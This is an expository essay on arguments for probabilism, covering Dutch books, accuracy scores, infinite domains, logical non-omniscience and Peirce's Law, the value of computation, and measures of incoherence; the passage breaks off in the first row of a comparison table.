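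Levinstein explains the idea with a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella. Given how much she dislikes getting wet and carrying an umbrella for nothing, she should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5. For this decision, a credence of 0.5 is as good as one of 0.9. Her credence makes her worse off only if it is above 2/5 and it stays dry, or below 2/5 and it rains. But if she doesn't yet know which decisions she will face, she can average the loss from a credence over all possible thresholds.

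Suppose a machine sells a ticket that pays $2 if it rains, at a price drawn at random from between nothing and $2. A reasoner with a credence of 0.6 in rain buys if the price is below $1.20. If it rains, she misses a profit whenever the price is above $1.20, and on average she makes 16 cents less than someone who already knows the weather. If it stays dry, she loses the price of the ticket whenever it is below $1.20, and on average she does 36 cents worse. These shortfalls, in dollars, are the Brier scores for her credence in rain. If a second machine sells tickets on no rain in the same way, a reasoner with credences of (0.6, 0.6) falls short by 52 cents on average whether or not it rains, while one with credences of (0.5, 0.5) falls short by 50 cents.

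In general, let m(q) say how likely a decision with threshold q is to come up, multiplied by how much is at stake in it. The average cost of a credence x is then

∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq if the statement is true, and ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq if it is false.

Schervish's theorem is that these formulas always give a proper score, and a strictly proper one if m is positive almost everywhere. With a few uninteresting exceptions, every strictly proper score arises this way. The Brier score gives all thresholds the same weight. The logarithmic score, with m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

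This representation partly answers the objection that clever bookmakers are rare. The ticket machines are not set up to exploit anyone, yet (0.6, 0.6) still costs two cents more on average than (0.5, 0.5). However, the calculation assumes that she prices each ticket by her credence in that statement alone. If she followed Hedden's rule from the last section, which takes both credences into account, she would buy the same tickets as someone with (0.5, 0.5) and save the two cents.

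### Is accuracy a practical value in disguise?

Levinstein assumes that all value is practical in the end, and he uses Schervish's theorem to explain why strictly proper scores matter. Anyone who thinks she might face a decision with any threshold should evaluate her credences by a strictly proper score, and which score is right for her depends on the decisions she expects. Whether a homeowner's credence that her house will burn down is 0.01 or 0.0001 affects how much insurance she should buy, but whether it is one in a million or one in ten million affects nothing she will do.

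The choice of score can also affect which evidence to look for. In another of Levinstein's examples, a fan has a credence of 0.5 that her team won. She can either find out who pitched, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20% chance of learning the result. She should find out who pitched if she uses the Brier score, but take the 20% chance if she uses the logarithmic score.

A purely epistemic account cannot easily explain why absolute error, one of the most natural measures of distance, is not a legitimate measure of distance from the truth. *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* criticizes what it calls "epistemic puritanism", the view that practical interests should play no role in choosing an accuracy measure.

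But the theorem gives two ways of calculating the same number without settling which is more basic, so it doesn't show that accuracy is *only* practical. The two accounts differ about beliefs that nobody will ever act on. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd and 0.9 that it is even. On Levinstein's account, these credences do her almost no harm, since she is very unlikely to face a bet on them. On Joyce's account, she is as inaccurate as she would be with the same credences about rain. Joyce's verdict seems closer to what most people mean by accuracy.

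Levinstein's account also can't replace the betting argument. He starts by assuming that the agent has coherent credences, on the grounds that she would otherwise be open to a Dutch book. This lets him explain why coherent agents should use strictly proper scores, but he can't then use those scores as an independent reason to be coherent. He does not claim otherwise, and he allows that someone may yet find a purely epistemic defence of strict propriety.

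### A score that favours coherence

Strict propriety protects only coherent people from having to abandon their credences without new evidence. The philosopher John Norton objects that this unfairly biases the argument against anyone who thinks some incoherent credences are rational, and Pruss develops the objection.

Suppose someone thinks that credences of (0.6, 0.6) can be rational. She agrees that a good score should not make rational people want to change their credences for no reason, but she thinks this should also hold for people with credences of (0.6, 0.6). Under Pruss's rule for acting on incoherent credences, described in the last section, or any other rule that ranks a dominating option higher, she should prefer a sure score of 0.50 to a sure score of 0.52. So if the Brier score is the right measure, she should want to switch to (0.5, 0.5). A probabilist concludes that her credences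 are wrong, but she concludes that the Brier score is wrong, for the same reason that the probabilist rejected absolute error.

She can't demand a strictly proper, continuous score that leaves (0.6, 0.6) undominated, because the dominance theorem rules that out. But she has alternatives. Pruss proves that any bounded score that is proper for coherent credences can be extended to incoherent ones so that nobody who satisfies No Drop and is certain of tautologies expects to do better with other credences. He concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, but not very much.

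That seems fair, although the two sides don't start from quite the same position. Almost everyone agrees that coherent credences can be rational, so both sides can accept propriety for them, while her extra demand depends on the claim in dispute. Still, an argument meant to refute her can't assume that she is wrong. Joyce's original conditions avoid this problem because they don't mention expected scores, but they are open to Maher's objection.

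### Different scores, different replacements

Under every strictly proper score that treats X and not-X alike, (0.5, 0.5) dominates (0.6, 0.6), because someone with a credence of 0.5 in a statement expects 0.5 to score better than 0.6. This dominance is not guaranteed if the two statements have different weights. For example, if the Brier score, where lower is better, counts errors about not-X three times as much, (0.6, 0.6) scores 1.24 if it rains and 0.84 if it doesn't. (0.5, 0.5) scores 1.00 either way, which is worse if it doesn't rain. The nearest coherent pair by this weighted score is (0.45, 0.55), which dominates (0.6, 0.6) with scores of 1.21 and 0.81. But by the ordinary Brier score, (0.45, 0.55) does worse than (0.6, 0.6) if it rains. No coherent pair dominates (0.6, 0.6) by both scores.

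People care more about some subjects than others, though it would be odd to care more about a statement than about its negation. Aaron Bronfman argued in an unpublished paper that such differences weaken the accuracy argument. If a reasoner hasn't settled on one score, any replacement she considers for her credences may turn out to be less accurate in some world, by some legitimate measure. Some philosophers respond by choosing a single score, usually the Brier score. Joyce's view of vagueness suggests another response. He thinks the concept of accuracy may be too vague to fix a single measure, and that whatever holds under every way of making it precise is true of accuracy itself. Some coherent pair of credences dominates (0.6, 0.6) under each measure, so it is true that she could have been more accurate for certain, even if there is no fact about which pair would have made her more accurate.

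The case is harder when her evidence favours credences that don't dominate hers. Suppose a weather service she knows is reliable puts the chance of rain at 60%. The credences that fit this evidence are (0.6, 0.4), but they score worse than (0.6, 0.6) if it stays dry. None of the pairs that do dominate hers fit the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument depends on inaccuracy being the only fundamental fault a credence can have, since otherwise the dominating credences might be worse in some other respect. Defenders hope to show that respecting evidence is a way of pursuing accuracy, and they have given accuracy arguments for several principles about evidence. Until they finish that project, it is safer to read the dominance result as a criticism of (0.6, 0.6) than as advice to adopt (0.5, 0.5).

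### Infinitely many statements

The theorem of Predd and colleagues applies only to finite sets of statements. In *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, Nielsen (2022) points out that de Finetti's Dutch book argument has no such limit, which is awkward for anyone who wants to replace it with an accuracy argument.

With infinitely many statements, even coherent credences can be dominated. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, considers statements about an unknown whole number: "the number is at least 0", "the number is at least 1" and so on. Let the credence that the number is at least N be 1/√(N + 1). These credences are coherent, but their squares are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity. Only finitely many of the statements are true in any world, so the Brier score is infinite in every world. Someone who is certain that the number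 is 7 has a finite score in every world, and so dominates these credences.

Giving later statements smaller and smaller weights keeps the total finite and restores the theorem for a countable list. But Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, reports Pruss's proof that no strictly proper score exists if there are uncountably many statements, one for every set of worlds. There are more coherent sets of credences than ways to assign a score to each world, so two different sets must have the same score in every world.

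Nielsen obtains a general theorem by weakening the conditions on scores. One of his conditions is that people with coherent credences should expect them to score better than any incoherent credences, though not necessarily better than other coherent ones. But he acknowledges that a score that assigns 0 to all coherent credences and 1 to all others satisfies his conditions. Pruss uses the same score as an example of one that no opponent of probabilism would accept. Kelley worries more generally that weak conditions allow scores that don't measure inaccuracy.

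Kelley's alternative is to evaluate credences only in contexts where accuracy is well defined, such as a question involving finitely many statements. This works because any incoherent set of credences has a finite part that is itself incoherent. The betting argument relies on the same fact, since the bookmaker needs only finitely many tickets. Her version therefore removes most of the advantage that Nielsen found in the betting argument.

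### The worlds that the argument leaves out

Everything so far has assumed that exactly one of X and not-X is true. Dethier (2021), in *Accuracy, probabilism, and the insufficiency of the alethic*, asks what justifies that assumption if accuracy is all that matters. Suppose we add a third world in which both statements are true. In that world (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.32 and (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.50, so (0.5, 0.5) no longer dominates (0.6, 0.6). The pair (0.6, 0.6) is now a weighted average of the truth values in the three worlds, with a weight of 0.2 on the new world and 0.4 on each of the others, so no other pair dominates it.

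The natural reply is that no such world is possible, so nobody's beliefs will ever have to match it. Dethier objects that this reply would, absurdly, make it irrational to have been uncertain of water's composition before chemists discovered it. Many philosophers hold that "water is H₂O" could not have been false. If the argument excludes every impossible world, it also excludes those in which water is something else, so anyone who was less than certain that water is H₂O would have had dominated credences.

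To avoid this, a defender must exclude contradictory worlds but keep those in which water is not H₂O. Dethier argues that truth provides no basis for this distinction, because both kinds of world are equally impossible. But people need empirical evidence to rule out only the second kind. The accuracy argument therefore depends on a view about evidence as well as on the value of truth.

The betting argument depends on the same choice of worlds, as the case of the two long formulas showed. Excluding every world that can be ruled out without empirical evidence gives the right answer about rain and about water. But this is still too demanding for a bounded reasoner, because it excludes the worlds in which both formulas are true even when she has not had time to do the computation that rules them out.

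## A student who has not yet checked a tautology

A first-year logic student has just learned to draw up truth tables, and her teacher asks whether this formula is a tautology:

((p → q) → p) → p

The arrow means "if … then", and "p → q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Logicians call the formula Peirce's Law. It is true whether p and q are true or false, but few people can see that by looking at it. Her truth table has four rows. She starts with the two in which p is true and finds the formula true in both, because a conditional whose "then" part is true can't be false. With two rows left to check, she is fairly confident of the formula but not certain.

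Although this state of mind looks sensible, both arguments count against it if we consider only logically possible worlds, just as they counted against a credence of 0.1 in a claim about a remote digit of pi. Pettigrew, who uses the example of the student, concludes that these are the wrong worlds to judge her by.

### The worlds she has not ruled out

The idea comes from Hacking's 1967 paper, which called something personally possible for someone if, roughly, she doesn't know it to be false. In Pettigrew's version, a world is personally possible for her until something she has done, such as looking, remembering or calculating, rules it out. Halfway through the truth table, she has ruled out every world in which p is true and Peirce's Law is false, but not those in which both are false.

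Pettigrew reaches this choice of worlds by elimination. If it were irrational to choose an option whenever some alternative is better in the actual world, every unlucky gambler would be irrational. If instead the alternative had to be better in every world that could really have existed, it would have been irrational to doubt that water is H₂O before chemists discovered it, as Dethier's example showed. Someone who hasn't reasoned long enough to rule out a world with only finitely many primes would be irrational too. In all these cases the chooser could not see that the choice was bad, though a better-informed person could. She can see that a choice is bad only if some alternative is better in every world she has not ruled out.

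Mahtani, in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, objects to this way of proceeding. One can run either argument with many different sets of worlds, and who counts as irrational depends on the set. If the set contains only the actual world, everyone who is less than omniscient is open to a sure loss. If a defender picks the set on which only the people who already seemed irrational count as irrational, the argument begs the question against anyone who disagrees about them. Pettigrew does have a reason for his choice that doesn't mention the student, namely that rationality is a matter of doing one's best from one's own limited position. But he supports that reason with verdicts about who is and isn't irrational, so Mahtani's objection has some force. The arguments probably won't persuade anyone who already thinks the student irrational. They are still useful to people who accept the choice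 of worlds, because its consequences are often far from obvious.

Both arguments lead to a norm that Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism, on which a person's credences ought to be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds she has not ruled out. De Finetti's theorem about bets and the theorem of Predd and colleagues about scores hold for any finite set of worlds, even if some of them are logically impossible, and both count against exactly the same credences.

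### Three sentences and eight worlds

Pettigrew's main example has three sentences, A, B and C. C is "A or B", but the reasoner has not yet looked at its structure. For all she can tell, any combination of truth values is possible, so there are eight worlds to consider. Every assignment of credences from 0 to 1 is a weighted average of these worlds, so the norm permits every such assignment. For example, she may have credences of 0.5 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.3 in C.

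Then she reads C properly and sees that it says "A or B". This rules out the world in which C is true and the others false, along with the three in which C is false but A or B is true. Four worlds remain. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and no higher than their sum:

c(A), c(B) ≤ c(C) ≤ c(A) + c(B).

Her credence of 0.3 in C is now too low. At her own prices, she will buy a ticket on A for 50 cents and sell one on C for 30 cents, for a net cost of 20 cents. If A is true, so is C, and the two payouts cancel. If A is false, she collects nothing and must pay a dollar if C is true. So she loses at least 20 cents in each of the four worlds. She would have gained 80 cents in two of the worlds she has just ruled out, where A was true and C false.

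The accuracy argument leads to the same conclusion. If she changes her credences in A and C to 0.4 each, her Brier score improves in all four worlds. The total for A and C falls from 0.74 to 0.72 if both are true, from 0.34 to 0.32 if both are false, and from 0.74 to 0.52 if only C is true. If A had been true and C false, the change would have worsened the total from 0.34 to 0.52. So before she read C, there was neither a sure loss nor a sure improvement.

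Suppose her credences are 0.5 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.6 in C, which satisfy the inequality, and she then learns that A and B can't both be true. In each of the three remaining worlds, the truth value of C is the sum of the other two. The norm now requires the usual sum, c(C) = c(A) + c(B), so her credence in C should be 0.9 if the other two stay the same. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on A and a ticket on B for 90 cents in total and buy one on C from her for 60. She loses 30 cents in all three worlds, though she would have gained 70 cents if A and B had both been true. Credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 would have a Brier score 0.03 lower than hers in all three worlds. In the world where A and B are both true, their score would be higher than hers, 0.94 instead of 0.77.

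The student's truth table works in the same way. Suppose p is "it will rain", and her credence in it is 0.6. Before she fills in any rows, she may have any credence in Peirce's Law. Filling in the two rows where p is true rules out the worlds where p is true and the law is false, so her credence in the law must then be at least 0.6. The row where only q is true raises this minimum to her credence in "p or q", which might be 0.8, and the last row raises it to 1. Because the norm sets only a minimum, it would have allowed her to be certain of the law before she started the table.

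### How much the norm asks

The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci worries that a norm of this kind is empty. For any statement, someone might not have ruled out that it is false, so it can seem that nobody is ever required to be certain of anything. Pettigrew replies that this confuses two claims. There may be no statement that *everyone* must be certain of, but each person must still be certain of the statements that hold in every world *she* has not ruled out. Pettigrew has often proved in his logic classes that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he must be certain of it. He could still violate the norm, because ruling out worlds and forming credences are separate mental processes. If the second went wrong, he might have a credence of 0.5 in something he had proved.

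So the norm is weak, though not empty. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring quote Ellery Eells's 1985 complaint about Hacking's version, that it counts a person as rational as long as she is unaware of her incoherence. The norm allows someone who never reads C carefully to stay more confident of A than of "A or B" for the rest of her life.

Another objection is that the original problem recurs with the worlds the student has not ruled out. A formula might be true in all of them without her noticing, and requiring her to be certain of it then seems too demanding. Pettigrew answers that this can't happen, because she rules out a world only through her own thinking, and she would realize that she had done so.

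That answer is convincing for one world at a time, but less so for a long proof. Suppose a proof has two hundred lines, each of which obviously follows from the one before. When she checks a step, she rules out the worlds in which the earlier line is true and the later one false. Once she has checked every step, she has ruled out every world in which the first line is true and the last one false, because in any such world some line would be true and the next one false. Personal Probabilism therefore requires her to be at least as confident of the last line as of the first. But if she checked the steps in a random order over several weeks, she may never have noticed where they led, and so may not realize that she has ruled out all of these worlds.

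Skipper and Bjerring use essentially this argument to show that no stable middle way exists between two kinds of theory. A requirement to respect obvious entailments extends to unobvious ones, because if credence may not fall at any obvious step, it can't fall over a chain of them, and such chains lead to theorems that nobody finds obvious. Hacking saw this danger and imposed no such requirement. In his terms, A personally entails B for someone if "A and not B" is not personally possible for her. He treated this kind of entailment as a "degenerate concept with no closure conditions", because such conditions bring the theory back towards omniscience. Restricting the range of sentences, as the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed in 1983, doesn't help much, because even a language whose only letters are p and q contains Peirce's Law and infinitely many longer tautologies.

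### What she could infer in a few steps

Skipper and Bjerring think Hacking was right not to impose closure conditions. But they object that his theory leaves out what ordinary people can and can't infer, which distinguishes a competent student from a hopeless one. They add this by describing how credences could change through reasoning, and they place no requirements on credences at a single time.

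Their reasoner has a list of inference rules and enough resources to apply them n times. Each world she considers is just a collection of sentences, and may be as illogical as one likes. A step of reasoning adds to such a world a sentence that follows by one of the rules from those already in it. They prove that if B follows from A in at most n steps, and her credence in A is x, then some reasoning of at most n steps will bring her credence in B to at least x. For example, someone who is 70% confident of rain can become at least 70% confident of "rain or snow" in a single step. The result does not imply that she can follow chains of inferences of any length, because two inferences that each take n steps may take 2n together, which may be more than she can manage.

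However, this theory describes what she *could* come to believe and, as Francesco Berto and Mark Jago have pointed out, places no duty on her to take any of the steps. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory shouldn't try to impose such duties. Someone who drew every conclusion within her reach would fill her mind with trivia, just as someone who gathered all the evidence within reach would end up with a lot of useless evidence. That is a fair point against a duty to infer everything, but it doesn't help the student decide whether to fill in the next row.

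Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, do want a theory that gives the student an answer. In their opening example, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, the answer is on a note nearby, where Moriarty accidentally left it. It would obviously be reasonable for Watson to look at the note. But standard decision theory treats him as already certain of the solution, so it counts even the slight effort of looking as wasted.

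Elga and Rayo's remedy is to give Watson several sets of credences, each of which guides him under different conditions. They motivate this with a crossword puzzle that asks for a six-letter English word ending in MT. Many people who can spell "dreamt" will fail to find it. The information is available to them when they write a letter but not when they try to solve the puzzle. Elga and Rayo therefore list the conditions under which someone might have to choose, assign a coherent set of credences to each, and say that she should maximize expected utility using the set for her present condition. They require her to get the logic right only for the sentences she is attending to at the time. This lets Watson respect every obvious entailment when he thinks about it, without ever considering them all at once.

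Thinking then means moving one's attention. Moriarty offers to sell Watson a £5 ticket that pays £100 if a certain long sentence is true. The sentence is built from "it is sunny" and "it is windy", and it is a contradiction, but Watson at first thinks it might well be true. He looks at one small part, sees what it amounts to, looks at a larger part that contains it, and eventually finds that the sentence can't be true and declines the bet. At each stage he can compare the expected utility of accepting, declining and thinking further.

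Even this modest requirement is sometimes too strong, as Dogramaci showed with the example of a card dealt from a full deck. Suppose someone attends to "it is an ace" and "it is a heart", and correctly has credence 4/52 in the first, 13/52 in the second, and 1/52 in the card being the ace of hearts. To meet the requirement, she must have a credence of exactly 16/52 in "it is an ace or a heart", which most people would need a moment to work out. Elga and Rayo accept this and describe their model as a toy model.

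Wolfgang Schwarz has a more general doubt about such models. In *Logical omniscience*, he describes making a chess move that allowed checkmate in two. He already knew every fact that would explain the mistake, including that the bishop could reach a particular square, and so on for every later move. He finds it hard to say what impossible world he could have been taking seriously, whether one in which the bishop can't move there or one in which it can but poses no threat. He thinks the problem was access, since he had all the information but failed to convert it into a form he could act on.

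Dividing the mind into fragments comes closer to this, but Schwarz thinks it is still crude. People can often put two or three facts together and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. The colleague's two hundred lines are an extreme case, and Elga and Rayo's model doesn't handle it well. In the simple version they present, Watson never forgets, and each batch of logical information he acquires becomes available under all conditions, so once he has attended to every step, he has combined them all. Schwarz offers no replacement. He would like a theory of how people store and retrieve information that doesn't depend on the details of any one kind of mind, but he isn't sure one exists.

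### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers, including Declan Smithies, prefer to keep omniscience as an ideal. Smithies holds that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters, so the student falls short of this ideal as long as she is unsure of Peirce's Law.

Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* explains how this is compatible with the ordinary verdict that the student is doing fine. Suppose Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock, but it is twenty to six and she is an hour away. Given that, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims about what she ought to do are true. They rank the possible outcomes in the same way, but the second treats more of the circumstances as fixed. Similarly, the student ought to be certain of Peirce's Law, but given that she has checked only two rows of the truth table, she ought to be unsure.

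This makes the dispute seem smaller, but the ordinary verdict still depends on which limits we hold fixed. We could hold fixed the student's truth table as it stands, her intelligence or the human lifespan, and Carr argues that none of these choices is privileged. Carr concludes that only the ideal "ought" is free of convention. Even if that is right, the ordinary "ought" is more useful to a student who still has two rows of the table to fill in.

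Carr also discusses Dogramaci's example of a student who comes to believe Peirce's Law without any working. Most people would call her belief unjustified, although the rule "believe Peirce's Law" never leads to a falsehood. Carr's explanation, which draws on Dogramaci's, is that people need to trust one another's conclusions, so they settle on a small set of inferences that anyone can check, and they disapprove of the rest. Neither the betting argument nor the accuracy argument gives grounds for criticizing this student, because she loses no bets and couldn't be more accurate.

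### Whether to finish the table

Hacking anticipated the complaint that his theory would excuse people from thinking. In the classical theory, he wrote, the Dutch book argument serves "to club a man into reasoning", and he suggested that something else might do this better. Skipper and Bjerring take him to mean a bookmaker who knows no more than the bettor. Pettigrew points instead to a theorem in Hacking's paper about the value of information, which Good also published that year.

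Suppose she has to choose among several options tomorrow and can first find out the answer to some question. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible answers, P(Eᵢ) her credence in each, and U(a | Eᵢ) the expected utility of option a if Eᵢ is the answer. Good's theorem is that

Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) · maxₐ U(a | Eᵢ) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) · U(a | Eᵢ).

The left-hand side is what she expects if she finds out before choosing, and the right-hand side is what she expects if she chooses without finding out. The left-hand side is at least as large because whichever option is best now will still be available after each answer, so she will then choose either that option or one she expects to be better. The theorem assumes that she updates by conditionalization. The two sides are equal if some option would remain a best choice after every answer she thinks possible. Otherwise the information has a positive value, and she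 should get it if what she gives up to get it is worth less than that.

The accuracy version replaces the options with sets of credences and the utility with accuracy. Under a strictly proper score, if learning an answer would change her credences, the new credences have higher expected accuracy than her present ones, as calculated with the new credences. She therefore expects to gain accuracy whenever some answer she thinks possible would change her credences at all. This condition is easier to meet than the practical one, since many changes in credence don't affect what anyone does.

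For example, suppose that she has a credence of 0.5 that some remote digit of pi is even, and that she will win one unit of utility if she guesses its parity correctly. If she guesses now, her expected winnings are 0.5. If she computes the digit first, she is sure to win 1. The computation therefore adds 0.5 to her expected winnings, and she should carry it out if the time and effort reduce her utility by less than that. Her current credence has a Brier score of 0.25 whether the digit is even or odd. Computing the digit would reduce that score to zero, so the gain in accuracy is 0.25. Without the prize, the computation would have no practical value, but it would still improve her accuracy by 0.25.

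If the student's credence in "even" is p, the computation is worth p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, in prize money, and it improves her expected accuracy by p(1 − p). A partial result can improve her expected accuracy without increasing her expected prize. Suppose p is 0.8, and a quick check will move it to 0.9 with probability 2/3 or to 0.6 with probability 1/3. She will guess "even" in both cases, so the check by itself has no practical value, but it lowers her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.14.

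Suppose the question is worth five marks and the student is 80% confident that the formula is a tautology. Finishing the table would raise her chance of a correct answer from 0.8 to 1, which adds one mark to her expected score. If she could expect to gain more than that by spending the same two minutes on another question, she should write "tautology" and move on. Otherwise, she should finish the table. Pettigrew likes this approach because it adjusts to the person. A lecturer who has proved one of De Morgan's laws a hundred times can confirm it again with almost no effort and has no excuse for being unsure of it, whereas a beginner might have one. The approach also lets him explain why ideal reasoners should be logically omniscient. If thinking took no time or effort, they would have no reason to stop, although gathering empirical evidence would still take both.

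This answers Skipper and Bjerring's worry about trivia, because the theorem supports only inferences that are worth the effort. It also yields advice for the student that their own theory does not. But it works less well for overconfident people. Personal Probabilism permits the student to start with a credence of 0 in Peirce's Law, since she hasn't ruled out the worlds in which the law is false. If she does, she will expect drawing up the truth table to be a waste of time, for both marks and accuracy. Neither the norm nor the theorem gives grounds for criticizing her, although she is certain of something false that a four-row table would correct. The theorem takes her starting credences as given, and what these should be before she has a proof is a separate problem.

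Her credences may also be too sparse to determine what a computation is worth. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in each of two long formulas and can win a prize by guessing whether they have the same truth value. Her credences fit a weighting in which the formulas are certain to agree, which makes the computation worthless. They also fit one in which all four combinations of truth values are equally likely, which makes it worth half the prize. Under Pettigrew's rule, she is obliged to compute only if computing is better on every weighting that fits her credences, so here she may choose either way.

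Finally, estimating what a computation is worth also takes computation. The student could ask whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on. Elga and Rayo admit that at some point one must simply pick something. They treat expected utility as a standard by which an observer can judge Watson's choices, and they don't expect Watson to calculate it. This stops the regress, but Watson may then fall short of a standard he had no time to apply, which was the original problem with requiring omniscience.

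### The price of accuracy

In the practical version, the effort of thinking and its benefit are both measured in units of utility, so she can subtract one from the other. In the accuracy version, the benefit is measured in Brier points, while the thinking still takes time and effort. To decide whether to compute a digit for its own sake, she needs an exchange rate between Brier points and utility. If the computation uses up 0.01 units of utility and lowers her Brier score by 0.25 points, it is worthwhile only if she values a point at more than 0.04 units.

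The accuracy argument doesn't supply this number. Doubling the Brier score gives another strictly proper score, with the same dominated credences but twice the gain from computing the digit. Scoring "the digit is odd" as a separate statement also doubles the gain. Under the logarithmic score, the gain for "even" alone is about 0.69. These differences don't matter when asking whether one set of credences is more accurate than another in every world, but they do when weighing accuracy against lunch.

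Pettigrew leaves the rate to the individual, who has to say how much she would give up for a given increase in accuracy. But a single rate for all subjects would have odd results. If she would give up 0.05 units for a Brier point and computing each digit of pi uses 0.01, each digit brings a small net gain. She should keep computing digits as long as each one uses that little and she has nothing better to do. Most people would say that the accuracy of their opinions about remote digits is worth almost nothing to them, but they might give up a good deal to be right about their own health or the origin of the universe.

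Levinstein's practical account of accuracy would supply an exchange rate between accuracy and utility, because it treats a Brier score as the average utility that someone loses by having a credence, taken over the decisions she might face. But if she expects never to make a decision that depends on the digit, that average is zero, and so is the value of computing the digit. The account therefore removes the one case in which the two versions of Good's theorem gave different advice. Someone who thinks that accuracy matters for its own sake can keep that case, but has to find the exchange rate elsewhere.

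## Correcting incoherent credences a little at a time

The reasoner with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain can correct them quickly, but someone with opinions about several hundred logically linked statements may never become fully coherent. She may still be able to remove some of the incoherence, and she needs to know whether that is worth the effort. The arguments for probabilism don't settle this, because they only distinguish coherent credences from incoherent ones.

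### Why full coherence is out of reach

Suppose a reasoner knows that Ann, Ben and Cal each voted yes or no on a proposal. She has a credence of 0.9 that Ann and Ben voted differently, 0.9 that Ben and Cal did, and 0.9 that Ann and Cal did. Any two of these credences are coherent together. But at most two of the three statements can be true, so coherent credences in them sum to at most 2, and hers sum to 2.7. She won't discover the incoherence by checking pairs, and in a larger collection it might involve hundreds of statements at once.

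The general problem, which computer scientists call probabilistic satisfiability, is to decide, given a list of formulas and a probability for each, whether any weighting of the worlds produces those probabilities. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) points out that, by de Finetti's theorem, this is the same as deciding whether the list is coherent. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone given the right evidence can quickly verify a correct "yes" answer, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other with that property.

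*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) briefly explains why coherence is hard to check. If credences in K formulas are coherent, some weighting of at most K + 1 worlds produces them. Checking the arithmetic for those worlds is easy, but finding them is hard. When every credence is 1, the list is coherent exactly when some world makes all the formulas true, and deciding whether such a world exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. So no method can check every list in polynomial time unless all NP-complete problems can be solved that quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. Many particular lists are still easy to check.

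A different limit applies when there are infinitely many possibilities. De Finetti wanted to allow a fair lottery over all whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 but some number is certain to win. Such a lottery satisfies the addition law for any finite number of alternatives but not for infinitely many, so mathematicians call it *merely* finitely additive. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, proves that no merely finitely additive probability measure on a countably generated algebra (a collection of sets built from a countable list) is computable. A measure is computable in this sense if a machine with unlimited time and memory can read an infinite description of a set and output better and better approximations to its probability.

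In the lottery, the machine might read that a set contains 0, then 1, then 2. At some point it has to give a first estimate of the set's probability. No estimate can be close to correct in every case, because the probability is 1 if the set contains every number and 0 if it contains only the numbers listed so far.

Lopez-Wild summarizes the result as showing that there are no computable finitely additive probability measures, but it doesn't rule out measures that also obey the addition law for infinite series. For example, a lottery that gives the numbers probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is computable. The theorem also depends on how the machine receives the set. Given a finite description such as "every number except 3 and 8", a simple program could give the set's correct probability in de Finetti's lottery. For a reasoner with a long but finite list of opinions, NP-completeness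 is the more serious obstacle.

### How far from coherent

One way to measure incoherence is by how much a bookmaker could be sure of winning. He can make this amount as large as he likes by raising the stakes, so the measure divides it by the sum of the stakes. The stake on a statement is what the ticket pays if the statement is true. The reasoner with credences of (0.6, 0.6) loses 20 cents on two one-dollar tickets, so her incoherence is 0.1.

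This number is also her distance from the nearest coherent credences, measured by the largest change to any single credence. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) changes each credence by 0.1, and no coherent pair is closer, because the sum has to fall by 0.2. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a paper mainly about language models, Dragonevskiy (2026) gives a short proof that the two numbers are always equal, and credits the result to De Bona and Finger and to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane.

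Half of the proof uses only the definition of coherence. Suppose some coherent credences y differ from hers, c, by at most d on every statement, and the sizes of the bookmaker's stakes S add up to 1. If we average her results over the worlds with the weights that produce y, we get S·(y − c). This is at least −d, so she can't lose more than d in every world. The other half, that a bookmaker who chooses the best stakes can always guarantee a profit equal to the smallest such d, follows from a minimax theorem of the kind used in game theory. In the voting example, he sells her three tickets that can each pay a third of a dollar. She pays 90 cents and collects at most 67, so she loses at least about 23 cents. This matches the amount by which each credence must change, from 0.9 to 2/3.

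Dividing by the largest single stake instead gives a measure equal to the *sum* of the changes, which is 0.2 for (0.6, 0.6). If she also has credences of 0.6 and 0.6 about an unrelated election, the first measure stays at 0.1, while the second doubles to 0.4. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares several measures and argues that one betting measure and a corresponding distance measure best capture overall incoherence.

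Incoherence can also be measured in terms of accuracy, as the squared distance from her credences c to the nearest coherent credences p. For (0.6, 0.6), this is 0.02. As the projection proof showed, moving to p improves her Brier score by at least this much in every world. This is the largest guaranteed improvement available to her, because under the weights that produce p, switching to any alternative f improves the score by |c − p|² − |f − p|² on average. For other strictly proper scores, the gap belonging to the score replaces squared distance.

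The measures can rank people differently. Suppose Ann has credences of (0.6, 0.6) about both the rain and the election, while Bob has (0.62, 0.62) about the rain and (0.5, 0.5) about the election. Bob is more incoherent by the first betting measure, with a score of 0.12 to Ann's 0.10, but Ann is more incoherent by squared distance, with 0.040 to Bob's 0.029.

### Three moves from (0.6, 0.6)

The table shows three ways of becoming less incoherent, with X for "it will rain".

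| Credences in X and not-X | Sure loss per unit staked | Brier score if X is true | Brier score if X is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6), the start | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
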